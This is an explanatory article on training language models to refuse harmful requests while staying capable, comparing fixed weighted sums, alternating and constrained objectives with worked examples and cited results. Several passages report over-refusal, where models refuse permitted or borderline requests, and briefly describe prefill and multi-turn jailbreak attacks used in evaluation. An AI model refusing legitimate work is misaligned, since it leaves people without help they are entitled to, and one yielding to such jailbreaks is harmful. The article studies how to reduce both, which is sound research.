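# Alternating versus blended objectives when training models to refuse yet stay capable

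## The two training goals and the boundary between refused and answered requests

Developers first train a large language model on a vast body of text, then on examples of how it should respond to people. In this second stage they usually have two goals, which are to make the model refuse certain requests, or lose certain knowledge altogether, and to keep it able and willing to help with everything else. These goals interfere with each other because training that strengthens refusal can make a model refuse harmless questions, and training on other tasks can weaken its refusals. A developer can mix the two goals in every training step, alternate between them, turn one into a limit that training must respect, or edit the steps so that neither goal undoes the other. Researchers disagree about how much the choice matters.

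### The two objectives

Each goal has to be expressed as a loss, a number computed from examples that is high when the model does badly. Training adjusts the model to lower this number. The suppression objective is the loss that trains a model to refuse harmful requests or lose specified knowledge. The capability objective is the loss that trains it to keep answering permitted requests well.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) contains two requests that can illustrate the objectives in refusal training. One user asks for "a book about how to manipulate someone emotionally", and the suppression objective pairs that request with a refusal. Another user, aggrieved, asks whether the bosses really did "shitcan the entire project", and the capability objective pairs that question with an ordinary, sympathetic answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat,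 an older open model, refused to discuss the cancellation and objected to the language. Both objectives can use the same formula, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the wanted response, averaged over the examples. The result is near zero when the model gives the wanted responses probabilities close to one, and it grows as they become less likely.

Machine unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself. The developer specifies a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the data on which the model should still perform well. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) defines exact unlearning as obtaining the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. Practical methods approximate this by minimising a forget loss plus a constant times a retain loss. For example, *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trains a model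 to answer "No idea" to questions about forgotten topics such as the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. The model should still answer questions on neighbouring subjects.

Much of the research on combining the two objectives concerns unlearning, so it applies only partly to refusal. A model that refuses to explain how to make a toxin but still knows how has not unlearned anything. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) argues that if unlearning in models that handle both images and text is tested only by whether the target answer disappears, the model can end up inventing answers, or refusing while keeping the knowledge.

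Refusal training and unlearning can also use different losses. Refusal training moves the model towards a definite response, while gradient ascent, a common unlearning loss, only lowers the probability of one particular answer. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) attributes gibberish and made-up answers to this kind of loss, because nothing in it controls where the probability goes instead. The loss also has no lower bound, so it can keep working against the capability objective long after the model has stopped giving the answer.

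Some unlearning work is much closer to refusal training. The refusal-based methods described in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) minimise the same quantity as refusal training, the negative log-probability of a refusal given the question. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) puts most gradient-based methods at the lowest of three levels, where the model stops producing the material under ordinary prompting but may still retain it. Findings about how two objectives interfere probably carry over from methods like these to refusal training. Findings from gradient ascent need more caution, and findings about how thoroughly knowledge is removed have little relevance to refusal.

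### One update with two weights

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers written together as θ. The gradient of a loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Training moves every parameter a small way in the opposite direction. With L_cap for the capability objective, L_sup for the suppression objective and ∇ for "the gradient of", a general update is

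θ ← θ − η(a·∇L_cap + b·∇L_sup)

Here the learning rate η sets the step size, and the weights a and b set how much each objective contributes to the step.

Two gradients conflict when their inner product, the sum of their entry-by-entry products, is negative. A small step for one objective alone then makes the other worse. For example, if a model had only two parameters, with ∇L_cap = (3, 1) and ∇L_sup = (−1, 2), the inner product would be 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1, so the gradients would conflict. A small step on capability alone would lower L_cap by about 10η and raise L_sup by about η. But a step with a = b = 1 would move against the summed gradient (2, 3) and lower both losses, by about 9η and 4η.

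A blended step can still lower L_sup when the two gradients conflict, although people often describe conflict as ruling out any blend. A small weighted-sum step raises L_sup only if a times the size of the negative inner product exceeds b times the squared length of ∇L_sup, which in the example means a must be more than five times b. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) states that under conflict a weighted-sum update forces a compromise that degrades safety. Yi and colleagues studied safe fine-tuning, in which a company adapts an already safe model to a customer's data, and they measured the cosine between the two gradients (0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions). The cosine fell from 0.02 when the customer's data contained no harmful examples to −0.16 when it contained only harmful ones. A cosine of −0.16 is an angle of about 99 degrees, so even in the worst case the gradients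 were far from opposite.

Unlearning papers often reverse the sign by taking the gradient of a forget loss that training is supposed to raise. The two goals then conflict when the inner product of the gradients is positive, and *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives that a step to improve retained performance hurts forgetting in that case. If L_sup always stands for a loss that training lowers, a negative inner product means conflict in both fields.

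The methods differ in how they choose a and b. A fixed weighted sum, or blended objective, holds both constant throughout training. An alternating schedule sets one of them to zero for each step or short block of steps, and switches which one is zero many times. A phased schedule switches only a few times, between long stages, or changes the weights according to a plan the developer sets in advance.

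In the two-parameter example, one capability step followed by one suppression step lowers the losses by 9η and 4η, the same as a single blended step. This is an approximation that holds for small steps, so any advantage of alternation must come from what it leaves out. One possible source is the optimiser state. Adam, a widely used optimiser, computes each step from running averages of past gradients, so a step with b = 0 still depends partly on earlier suppression gradients.

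In the constrained approach, the developer sets a limit on harm or capability loss during training, and a Lagrange multiplier supplies the weight. If the limit is on harm, the multiplier is b, which rises while measured harm is above the limit and falls while it is below. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, instead limit capability loss in unlearning experiments on image and toxicity tasks. The multiplier is then a, and after each step they add to it a constant times the difference between the current loss on part of the retained data and the loss on that data before unlearning.

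Gradient projection, also known as gradient surgery, removes from one objective's gradient the part that opposes the other's. With two gradients, this means recalculating the weights a and b at each step from the gradients' lengths and the angle between them. Some versions remove whatever lies in a protected subspace, meaning a set of directions, and two weights can no longer describe the update. Chen and colleagues, for example, use ten directions extracted from the gradients of harmful requests.

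### Three kinds of request

The refusal boundary separates the requests a trained model refuses from those it answers. Three kinds of request show where it lies. The model should refuse harmful requests and answer plainly harmless ones, such as a request for a recipe. It should also answer borderline requests, which are permitted but resemble forbidden ones in wording or topic. Chen and colleagues give the example of a player asking how to kill someone in a mobile game. Refusing a permitted request is called over-refusal, and it happens mostly with borderline requests.

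Chen and colleagues found some evidence of why when they compared gradients in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The gradients of harmful requests had little in common with those of plainly harmless requests but were substantially more similar to those of borderline requests. They were also closer to the gradient for refusing a borderline request than to the gradient for answering it helpfully. Training the model to refuse a would-be murderer therefore tends to make it more likely to refuse the gamer's question too, unless something else in training counteracts the effect.

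A single boundary between refused and answered requests is a simplification. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from a pupil or from somebody building explosives. In the paper of the same name, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that an all-or-nothing boundary suits such requests badly, since a model can often answer them safely at a high level. The boundary can also vary by user. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse a wider range of risky requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, according to the model's *Safety overview* (2026). Training also doesn't determine everything a customer sees. Anthropic runs separate classifiers alongside its Fable 5.1 model, and these block some benign uses too.

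### Measuring both sides

The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model helps with. Researchers usually have a second language model judge the responses, and the measured rate depends on what they ask the judge. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), a model without chat training refused 56.3% of 200 unsafe prompts and gave a harmful response to 27.3%. At least 16% of the responses were neither refusals nor harmful, so counting every non-refusal as compliance would have overstated the harm.

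The over-refusal rate is the share of permitted requests that the model refuses, and researchers measure it mostly on borderline ones. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) draws on three current test sets: XSTest, with 250 handwritten safe prompts; OR-Bench-Hard, with 1,320 prompts that a language model rewrote and a group of moderation models filtered; and the FalseReject test set, with 1,187 prompts that human annotators checked. Newer work tries to come closer to real use. For example, *SSP-Bench* (2026) generates its questions under instructions to keep them short and casual, use sensitive words, and leave out justifications such as "for my thesis". Most of these sets score each prompt separately, so a model can do well on them and still switch from answering to refusing when a user rewords the question. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) aims to fill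 this gap with groups of paraphrases.

Developers measure capability with general benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. These benchmarks contain few questions that a model might refuse. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-Chat on 500 examples, 100 of them borderline, its compliance on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 20% to 59%, while its MMLU score went from 53.7% to 53.6%. MMLU scores alone would not have shown that the model refused too often or that fine-tuning reduced those refusals.

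An average over all permitted requests has the same weakness. If one permitted request in fifty is borderline and over-refusal on those rises from 10% to 60%, the overall rate rises by only one percentage point. Cheng and colleagues criticize unlearning research for this problem and split the retain set into examples closely related to the forget set and examples remote from it. Even an average over the close examples can hide differences between topics. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, 4.2% of answers to neighbouring questions were refusals or broken repetitions of a refusal, but the rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions and 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars.

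A model can refuse more harmful requests simply by refusing more of everything, so its refusal rates on harmful and permitted requests need to be read together. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, use signal detection theory to separate a model's ability to tell the two kinds of request apart from its overall tendency to refuse. Let H be the share of harmful requests the model refuses, F the share of permitted requests it refuses, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then d′ = z(H) − z(F) measures how well the model tells the two kinds apart, and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] measures its reluctance to refuse. A model that refuses 90% of harmful and 10% of permitted requests has a d′ of about 2.56, as does one that refuses 96% and 21%. The second model looks safer on a benchmark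 of harmful requests only because its threshold for refusing is lower.

Each trained model can be plotted as a point on a chart of harmful compliance against over-refusal. The trade-off curve, or Pareto front, is the set of results in which neither measure can improve without the other getting worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and was more helpful on legitimate ones. Anthropic reports that in cyber-related coding tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refused more often. Neither comparison is evidence for a particular schedule, because successive models differ in far more than how their makers combined the two losses.

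There are four main views on how to reach the best point on that chart. The simplest is that a weighted sum with fixed, well-chosen weights does as well as any more elaborate method. Advocates of alternation think a model learns both goals better when each step, or each long phase, trains only one. Advocates of a constraint want the developer to specify how much harm or capability loss is tolerable and let the training process set the weight. Supporters of gradient correction would rather remove the conflicting part of each step than outweigh it.

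## The case for a fixed weighted sum

The simplest way to pursue both goals is to add the two losses and keep the weights constant:

L = w·L_sup + (1 − w)·L_cap

The developer picks a weight w between 0 and 1, trains the model, and measures harmful compliance and over-refusal. If the model refuses too much, the developer lowers w and trains again. People who favour this method accept that the goals conflict, but they think choosing w well is enough to settle it.

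### One loss and one backward pass

To compute a gradient, training software runs examples forward through the network to get the loss, then works backward to find how much each parameter contributed to it. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so a blended objective needs only one backward pass per step. Methods that edit gradients need one pass for each objective and must hold the separate gradients in memory. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) reports that computing separate gradients cut training speed from about 12 steps a second to about 5 for small translation models trained on two language pairs. An alternating schedule also needs only one backward pass per step, so blending saves computation compared with gradient editing but not compared with alternation.

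Many developers set the weight w implicitly, by choosing the share of refusal examples and ordinary examples they mix in the same batches. Xin and colleagues built their weighted sums this way. The expected loss is the same as with explicit weights, though with batches of one or two examples a mixture comes close to random alternation. Weighted sums are also common when training uses rewards. According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most studies that align language models to several objectives combine the rewards into one number, although some of them adjust the weights during training.

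The weighted sum also has a mathematical guarantee. If training finds the lowest possible value of the sum, no other model can do better on one objective without doing worse on the other, because a model that did would have an even lower sum. The result therefore lies on the trade-off curve. If both losses are convex (bowl-shaped), every point on the curve minimizes the sum for some choice of weights, so a developer can reach any of them by trying enough weights. Xin and colleagues conclude that in the convex case no algorithm can beat a well-chosen weighted sum trained to convergence. The losses of neural networks aren't convex, so no fixed weight may reach some trade-offs, and training seldom finds the lowest possible value anyway. The guarantee also covers only the losses, while a developer cares about refusals on prompts the model has never seen.

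### The multi-task studies of 2022 and 2023

Most of the evidence for a fixed weighted sum comes from three studies of general multi-task learning, none of which involved refusal or unlearning. The studies responded to a series of papers proposing specialised optimisers, which recompute the weights or edit the gradients at every step. Those papers usually reported that their optimisers beat a plain sum.

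Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, tested the simplest version, in which every task has a weight of one. They compared it with PCGrad, a gradient projection method, and four other specialised optimisers. The tasks were reading two overlaid digits, recognising 40 facial attributes in CelebA photos, labelling and judging depth in Cityscapes street scenes, and controlling a simulated robot arm in Meta-World. They added standard regularisation to stop models from memorising their training data, and on CelebA they tuned its strength separately for each method.

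No optimiser consistently beat the plain sum. On CelebA, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the data. On the 50-task version of Meta-World, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or two other optimisers. The CelebA comparison rests on three runs per method with overlapping confidence intervals, so it can't rule out small differences.

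When Kurin and colleagues removed the regularisation on CelebA, the plain sum reduced the training losses quickly and then overfitted, while the specialised optimisers overfitted later. They suggested that the optimisers therefore work mainly as a compute-heavy form of regularisation. Stopping the plain sum early gave comparable results. Something similar could happen in refusal training, where a model may train many times on the same few hundred examples.

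Xin and colleagues made a stronger claim, about tuned weights. They trained models to translate from English into French and one of Chinese, German or Romanian. They kept the models small so that the languages would compete for capacity, giving the specialised optimisers the best chance to help. For each language pair, they trained 54 models, covering nine mixing ratios and six learning rates, to trace the trade-off curve of the weighted sum. They also tuned the learning rate of the specialised optimisers.

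With Chinese and with German, every specialised optimiser landed on the same trade-off curve as the weighted sums. The weights these methods computed usually barely changed during training, so they were effectively fixed. With Romanian, which had far less data, a mixture of roughly 30% to 70% gave the best test results on both languages at once, while the specialised optimisers settled near equal weights and did clearly worse. Xin and colleagues also used the extra computing time that the specialised methods require to train a deeper model with a plain weighted sum. It ran at a similar number of steps per second to those methods and did better on both languages.

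Their image results show how easily poor tuning can look like progress. On CelebA, they measured a test error of 9.23% for the weighted sum, 9.35% for PCGrad and 9.53% for MGDA, a method that looks for steps that lower every loss. Earlier papers had reported errors from 8.71% to 9.99% for the weighted sum, a spread about four times as wide as the gap between the methods. In the translation experiments, using a coarse grid of learning rates changed the results six to seven times as much as the random seed did, so the usual check of repeating a run with new seeds would miss most of that uncertainty.

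Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, tested how much tuning the loss weights helps. One test used DomainNet, in which a model recognises objects in six styles of image, including photographs, sketches and infographics. They trained twelve models at once with different weights. Every five epochs, they replaced the worst quarter with copies of the best quarter and slightly altered the copies' loss weights. They then retrained a model with the loss weights this search had found. With a small network, the searched weights gave an average accuracy of 48.01%, equal weights 46.78% and PCGrad 42.78%. With a network four times as wide, the lead over equal weights shrank from 1.2 points to 0.4. On CelebA, the results were practically the same, at 91.28% for the best searched weights and 91.23% for equal weights.

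PCGrad's poor result on DomainNet calls for some caution because, as Royer and colleagues note, the specialised optimisers were not designed for a setting where the task stays the same and only the style of image changes. The searched weights also did not help with every style. In the small network, they raised accuracy on photographs from 55.6% to 60.4% but lowered it by 1.6 points on sketches and 1.0 on infographics. A developer who tunes w for the best average over all permitted requests could similarly worsen performance on borderline ones.

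### Later tests of equal and tuned weights

More recent work supports tuned fixed weights more than equal ones. Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, repeated the comparison with newer optimisers and tuned the baseline as the critics had demanded. Equal weights did as well as the specialised methods when a model had to classify both of two overlaid digits, but most of the specialised methods, especially the newer ones, did better when it had to classify one digit and redraw the other. On Cityscapes, an optimiser called IMTL led only after they added a third task, and its lead grew when they raised the number of object classes from 7 to 19. Even so, they found that suitable fixed weights could compete with the specialised methods.

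Equal weights should do well when two tasks use the same kind of loss, have similar labels and progress at similar speeds. The refusal and capability objectives can use the same loss formula, but refusals are short and repetitive, so a model probably learns them much faster than it learns to answer well. If so, equal weights would be a poor default.

*AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of weights can matter. It compares a shared model with separate models for each task. On Cityscapes, the shared model was 10.6% worse on average with equal weights and 1.4% better with the best of 20 sets of weights. On NuScenes, a large driving dataset, the figures were 1.1% worse and 0.4% better. Picking the best of 20 results makes the searched weights look somewhat better than they are, but hardly by enough to explain the gap on Cityscapes. Neither of these 2025 studies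 overturns Xin and colleagues' claim about tuned weights or tests it on language models.

### Weighted sums in refusal training

The most detailed refusal evidence comes from OpenAI, where Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, put the weighted sum in the reward instead of the loss. In reinforcement learning the model writes responses, a scoring function rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Mu and colleagues started with a reward model that scored only helpfulness and added a safety score:

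R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ comes from a second language model's judgement of the response, such as the probability that the response is a refusal or the probability that it scolds the user. The signs and sizes of the weights depend on the request, so a refusal can raise the reward on a harmful prompt and lower it on a permitted one.

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four responses to each training prompt, such as one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one harmful answer. They chose weights so that better responses would outscore worse ones by a margin. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and the weights stay fixed throughout reinforcement learning.

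Researchers on the team judged the resulting large models without knowing which was which. The model with rule-based rewards produced disallowed content in 2.7% of cases and refused 3.0% of permitted requests. A model trained on human rankings of safety responses produced no disallowed content but refused 15.3% of permitted requests. A model trained only for helpfulness produced disallowed content in 6.4% of cases and refused 1.9% of permitted requests. All three scored similarly on general benchmarks such as MMLU. The test had only 353 prompts, and these researchers had worked with the safety rules for a long time, but automatic tests showed the same pattern.

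Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand on a medium-sized model. They gave an ideal response +1, an acceptable one with style flaws +⅓, an unacceptable or illogical one −⅓, and one with disallowed content −1. In a second version, they multiplied these values by ten. The table gives the automatic grading results and the d′ values calculated from them, which measure how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from permitted ones.

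| Reward | Disallowed content | Over-refusal | d′ (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 15.1% | 4.4% | 2.7 |
| Fitted weights | 5.5% | 6.3% | 3.1 |
| Hand-set weights | 3.8% | 9.7% | 3.1 |
| Hand-set weights × 10 | 1.4% | 12.3% | 3.4 |
| Human rankings | 0.7% | 24.7% | 3.1 |

(The paper's table swaps the headings of its two error columns, as its text and other results make clear.) The fitted weights caused fewer needless refusals than the hand-set ones but let through more harm. The d′ values are rough, because disallowed content isn't quite the same as a missing refusal, and the differences among the last four rows are close to the noise. Still, the d′ values suggest that changing the weights mostly moved the model's threshold for refusing and had little effect on its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Advocates of fixed weights would expect this, since they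 see choosing a weight as choosing a point on the curve.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, used a weighted sum of losses. Their suppression objective has two parts of its own, added with equal weight. One trains the model to refuse even when the opening words of a harmful answer are already in place. If a request for a bioweapons tutorial is followed by "Step 1: Gather virus", the wanted continuation is still a refusal. The other part is an unlearning loss that lowers the probability of the harmful answer relative to the original model, with a pull that weakens as the answer becomes less likely. To preserve capability they added a retain term, the ordinary loss on 400 examples of harmless instructions. The total is

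L = 0.2·L_sup + 0.8·L_retain

Zhao and colleagues used these weights for both of their models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. On Llama, training cut the success rate of attacks that supplied the start of a harmful answer from 54.7% to 5.5%. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell from 57.7% to 56.5%, and the refusal rate on XSTest barely changed, from 40.9% to 40.7%. A variant that gives extra weight to the words that begin a refusal cut the attacks' success rate to 3.4% but raised the XSTest refusal rate to 44.0%. The basic method reduced the success rate of attacks spread over several turns of conversation only from 52.1% to 48.9%.

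The XSTest refusal rates are surprisingly high for safe prompts. Some of the refusals may have been correct, because Zhao and colleagues count 350 safe prompts, while XSTest has 250, plus 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

A developer who judges a value of w after one epoch could reject it for side effects that would fade with further training. On Gemma, most of the protection against these attacks appeared in the first of ten epochs, when capability generally dipped. Capability then recovered, and over-refusal often kept falling while robustness improved. Zhao and colleagues compared different losses under the same kind of blend and did not test alternation, so their results show that a fixed sum can work well, but not that it works best.

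*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem, the loss of safety when developers fine-tune a model on harmless data such as mathematics questions. It compared six training objectives using the same data and optimiser settings. Two of these are fixed weighted sums. One adds a penalty, with weight 0.001, on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. The other, ORPO, adds a term, with weight 0.05, that favours safe responses over unsafe ones.

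Of the six objectives, the two sums gave the most and least protection against jailbreak prompts when Llama-3.1-8B was trained on grade-school mathematics. Averaged over all amounts of training data, the prompts succeeded 6.8% of the time against the ORPO model and 11.5% against the KL model, compared with 8.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Vennemeyer and colleagues nevertheless credit both sums with limiting the growth of vulnerability in longer training. On the other three datasets, the six objectives were too close to separate. ORPO's protection also came with lower accuracy in mathematics. With the most training data, its accuracy was 60.0%, against 73.5% for inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks for bad behaviour in some training prompts so that the model won't produce it unasked. Attacks succeeded at almost the same rate against both, 8.7% for ORPO and 9.3% for inoculation prompting.

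These results show that the choice of terms in a weighted sum can matter a great deal. Vennemeyer and colleagues tried only one weight for the KL penalty, so the results don't show how well it could work. They also didn't test any objective whose weights changed during training.

### The cost of finding the weights

Opponents of fixed weights object that they have to be tuned, and that weights tuned for one setting often fail in another. Xin and colleagues concede that their grid search takes too much compute for routine use. On Cityscapes, most of their best models were trained with less than 20% of the weight on segmentation, because the segmentation loss was about ten times as large as the depth loss. The right weights therefore depend on the scale of the losses as well as the importance of the tasks. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on automatic prompt writing, reports that a single weight for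 its penalty on prompt length did not carry over between datasets, because accuracy and length varied over different ranges in each.

In refusal training, the way the software averages the loss can change how much each objective counts. Suppose a refusal is 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), an ordinary answer is 400, and the loss is 0.5 per token for both. If the software sums the loss over each response, the losses are 10 and 200, so with equal weights the ordinary answer contributes 20 times as much to the total. If it averages over the tokens in each response, the two contribute equally. A published weight of 0.2 is therefore hard to interpret without the accompanying code.

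The make-up of the data can also override the intended balance. When Mu and colleagues first trained a reward model on human rankings, safety examples made up only 1% of its data, yet the resulting chatbot refused every permitted request in their evaluation. Too few rankings for permitted requests included a refusal as a bad response, so the reward model had not learned to give refusals low scores.

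Defenders of fixed weights can reply that finding good weights need not take many full training runs. With one suppression objective and one capability objective, there is only a single ratio to search, so nine runs cover it in steps of a tenth. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of objectives, so the search becomes unmanageable only when there are many, though a developer who wants separate weights for several kinds of harm would soon have that problem. Some of the search can also be done on a smaller model, since Royer and colleagues found that the ranking of weights changed little between smaller and larger networks of the same family. Yang and colleagues avoid repeated runs by estimating good weights from the gradients and losses early in training and keeping them fixed for the rest. With a weighted reward like OpenAI's, a new reward model requires only a quick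 refit of the weights, although the developer still has to train the chatbot to see how it behaves.

The alternatives also have settings to tune. An alternating schedule needs a ratio of steps, a phased schedule needs lengths and an order, and a constraint needs a level and an update rate for its multiplier. All of them need a learning rate, and on CelebA the ranking of the methods depended heavily on it. A few gradient methods, such as IMTL, have no extra setting. But each method's own rule determines the point on the trade-off curve, and a developer who wants fewer refusals than the rule produces will have to reintroduce some kind of weight.

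This reply is a weaker argument against constraints. A developer can decide in advance that the model may comply with at most 1% of harmful requests, and that limit means the same thing when the model or the data change, but no one can predict the effect of setting w to 0.2.

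## The case for alternating between the two objectives

Advocates of an alternating schedule accept that a weighted sum is a sensible target. They argue that alternating gets at least as close to it with less memory and computing time. They also say it avoids the forgetting caused by training the objectives in two long stages. Alternating also lets the developer set a separate batch size and number of steps for each objective. The strength of these arguments depends largely on how long each turn lasts.

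### A worked example of block length

Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ. The capability objective is L_cap = ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1, and the suppression objective is L_sup = ½(θ + 1)², which is lowest at θ = −1. With equal weights, their sum is θ² + 1, so a blended run settles at θ = 0, halfway between the two minima.

With a step size of 0.1, each capability step closes a tenth of the distance between θ and 1, and each suppression step closes a tenth of the distance between θ and −1. A block of K steps therefore leaves a fraction r = 0.9^K of the distance. If the developer keeps alternating blocks of K steps, θ soon falls into a repeating cycle. Let x be its value at the end of each suppression block. The next capability block moves it to 1 + r(x − 1), and the suppression block after that must bring it back to x:

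x = −1 + r[2 + r(x − 1)]

The solution is x = −(1 − r)/(1 + r). At the end of each capability block, θ is equally far from 0 on the other side.

| Steps per block | θ after a suppression block | L_sup | L_cap | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 5 | −0.26 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 1.07 |
| 20 | −0.78 | 0.02 | 1.59 | 1.61 |
| 100 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

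Alternating in short blocks approximates the blended objective, but long blocks favour whichever objective came last. With blocks of 20, stopping one block earlier would produce a model at +0.78 instead of −0.78, with the two losses swapped.

A block is short if the model moves only a little during it, however many steps it contains. If the step size falls to 0.01, blocks of 20 steps settle at −0.10. The ratio of capability steps to suppression steps acts as a weight. Three capability steps for every suppression step keep θ between 0.42 and 0.58, close to the value of 0.5 that minimizes a sum of the two objectives with weights of ¾ and ¼.

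The example is an especially hard case because, between −1 and 1, any change that improves one objective worsens the other. A model with billions of parameters may have settings that suit both. The example also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, so each block of training would still affect updates in the next.

Something similar does happen in language models, though. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, moved a reasoning model's parameters much further than reinforcement learning did. The paper hypothesizes that these larger changes overwrite what reinforcement learning taught, and that the effect might reverse if reinforcement learning made the larger changes. An objective therefore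 benefits from coming last only if it moves the model far enough.

### Choosing the objective at random

The main theoretical work on alternation is *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* by Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024). They studied instruction tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), two objectives that developers commonly train one after the other. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on example answers to users' instructions. DPO uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a fixed reference model.

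Neither objective in Fernando and colleagues' study is quite a suppression objective. Preference data can teach refusal if the preferred response to a harmful request is a refusal, but the researchers measured neither harmful compliance nor over-refusal. Their results are evidence about forgetting between two training objectives and apply to refusal only by analogy.

Their basic method, ALRIGHT, tosses a weighted coin before every step. With probability λ the step uses a batch of preference data, and otherwise it uses a batch of instruction data. The expected loss for the step is

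E[L_step] = λ·L_pref + (1 − λ)·L_inst

Averaged over the coin tosses, ALRIGHT's step is exactly that of a blended run with weight λ, but the individual tosses add noise. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two objectives, the coin adds a variance of λ(1 − λ)‖g₁ − g₂‖², so the noise is greatest when the gradients are large and point in opposite directions. In the one-parameter example, with an even coin and a step size of 0.1, θ varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.23. Under strict alternation, θ strays from 0 by only 0.05. The coin causes more variation because it sometimes picks the same objective several times in a row. Reducing the step size to 0.01 lowers the standard deviation with the coin to 0.07.

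If ALRIGHT behaves like a weighted sum with added noise, the reason to prefer it has to be practical. Fernando and colleagues cite its lower memory use. DPO and instruction tuning take data in different formats and compute different losses, so a blended step has to build two separate computations and hold both in memory, while an alternating step builds only one.

### Two theorems about taking turns

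Fernando and colleagues proved one theorem about sequential training and another about ALRIGHT. Both theorems assume the language model is a softmax over fixed, bounded features, which amounts to training only its last layer. Both losses are convex in that setting.

The first theorem is a lower bound. Suppose a developer trains for T steps on preferences and then for T steps on instructions, ending with parameters θ_seq. There are datasets for which, whatever λ between 0 and 1 the developer cares about, and for any sufficiently large T,

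E[λ·L_pref(θ_seq) + (1 − λ)·L_inst(θ_seq)] − min_θ[λ·L_pref(θ) + (1 − λ)·L_inst(θ)] = Ω(1)

The Ω(1) means that the gap stays above some positive constant, so longer training never closes it.

The proof uses only one parameter, one preference example and one instruction example. The preference loss is log(1 + e^(θ/2 + 5)), which falls as θ decreases, and the instruction loss is log(1 + e^(−θ/2)), which falls as θ increases. Their equally weighted average is lowest at θ = −5, where it is about 2.58. With enough steps, the first stage pushes θ below −10. The second stage then moves it back past 0, where the average is at least 2.85. The two examples have different prompts, so the conflict doesn't depend on contradictory answers to the same question.

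However, the second stage passes near −5 on its way from −10 to 0, so a developer who monitored both losses could stop there, close to the optimum. The theorem therefore rules out a long, unmonitored second stage, but not every two-stage schedule. With many parameters, the path back may miss the best compromise, and stopping early would then help less.

The second theorem is an upper bound for ALRIGHT. If the step size is proportional to 1/√T, then for any λ

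E[λ·L_pref(θ_AL) + (1 − λ)·L_inst(θ_AL)] − min_θ[λ·L_pref(θ) + (1 − λ)·L_inst(θ)] = O(log T / √T)

where θ_AL is the final model. The gap shrinks towards zero as training gets longer. The expression log T/√T is 0.46 for 100 steps, 0.09 for 10,000 and 0.014 for a million, so the guaranteed improvement is slow. The shrinking step size is essential, because it is what damps the noise from the coin.

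Together the theorems support joint training over sequential training, but they don't support alternation over blending, because stochastic gradient descent on the weighted sum has the same kind of guarantee without the extra noise from alternation. Both theorems also assume convex losses, the case in which Xin and colleagues' conclusion in favour of a well-chosen weighted sum holds.

### Training whichever objective is further behind

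A coin ignores how well the model is doing. Fernando and colleagues' second method, MAXRIGHT, checks both objectives and trains the one that is further from its best achievable value. It compares

λ(L_pref − L*_pref) and (1 − λ)(L_inst − L*_inst)

where L* is the lowest loss that training on that objective alone can reach, and it takes a step on whichever is larger. The developer has to estimate the two L* values with separate training runs, but can then reuse them for every λ.

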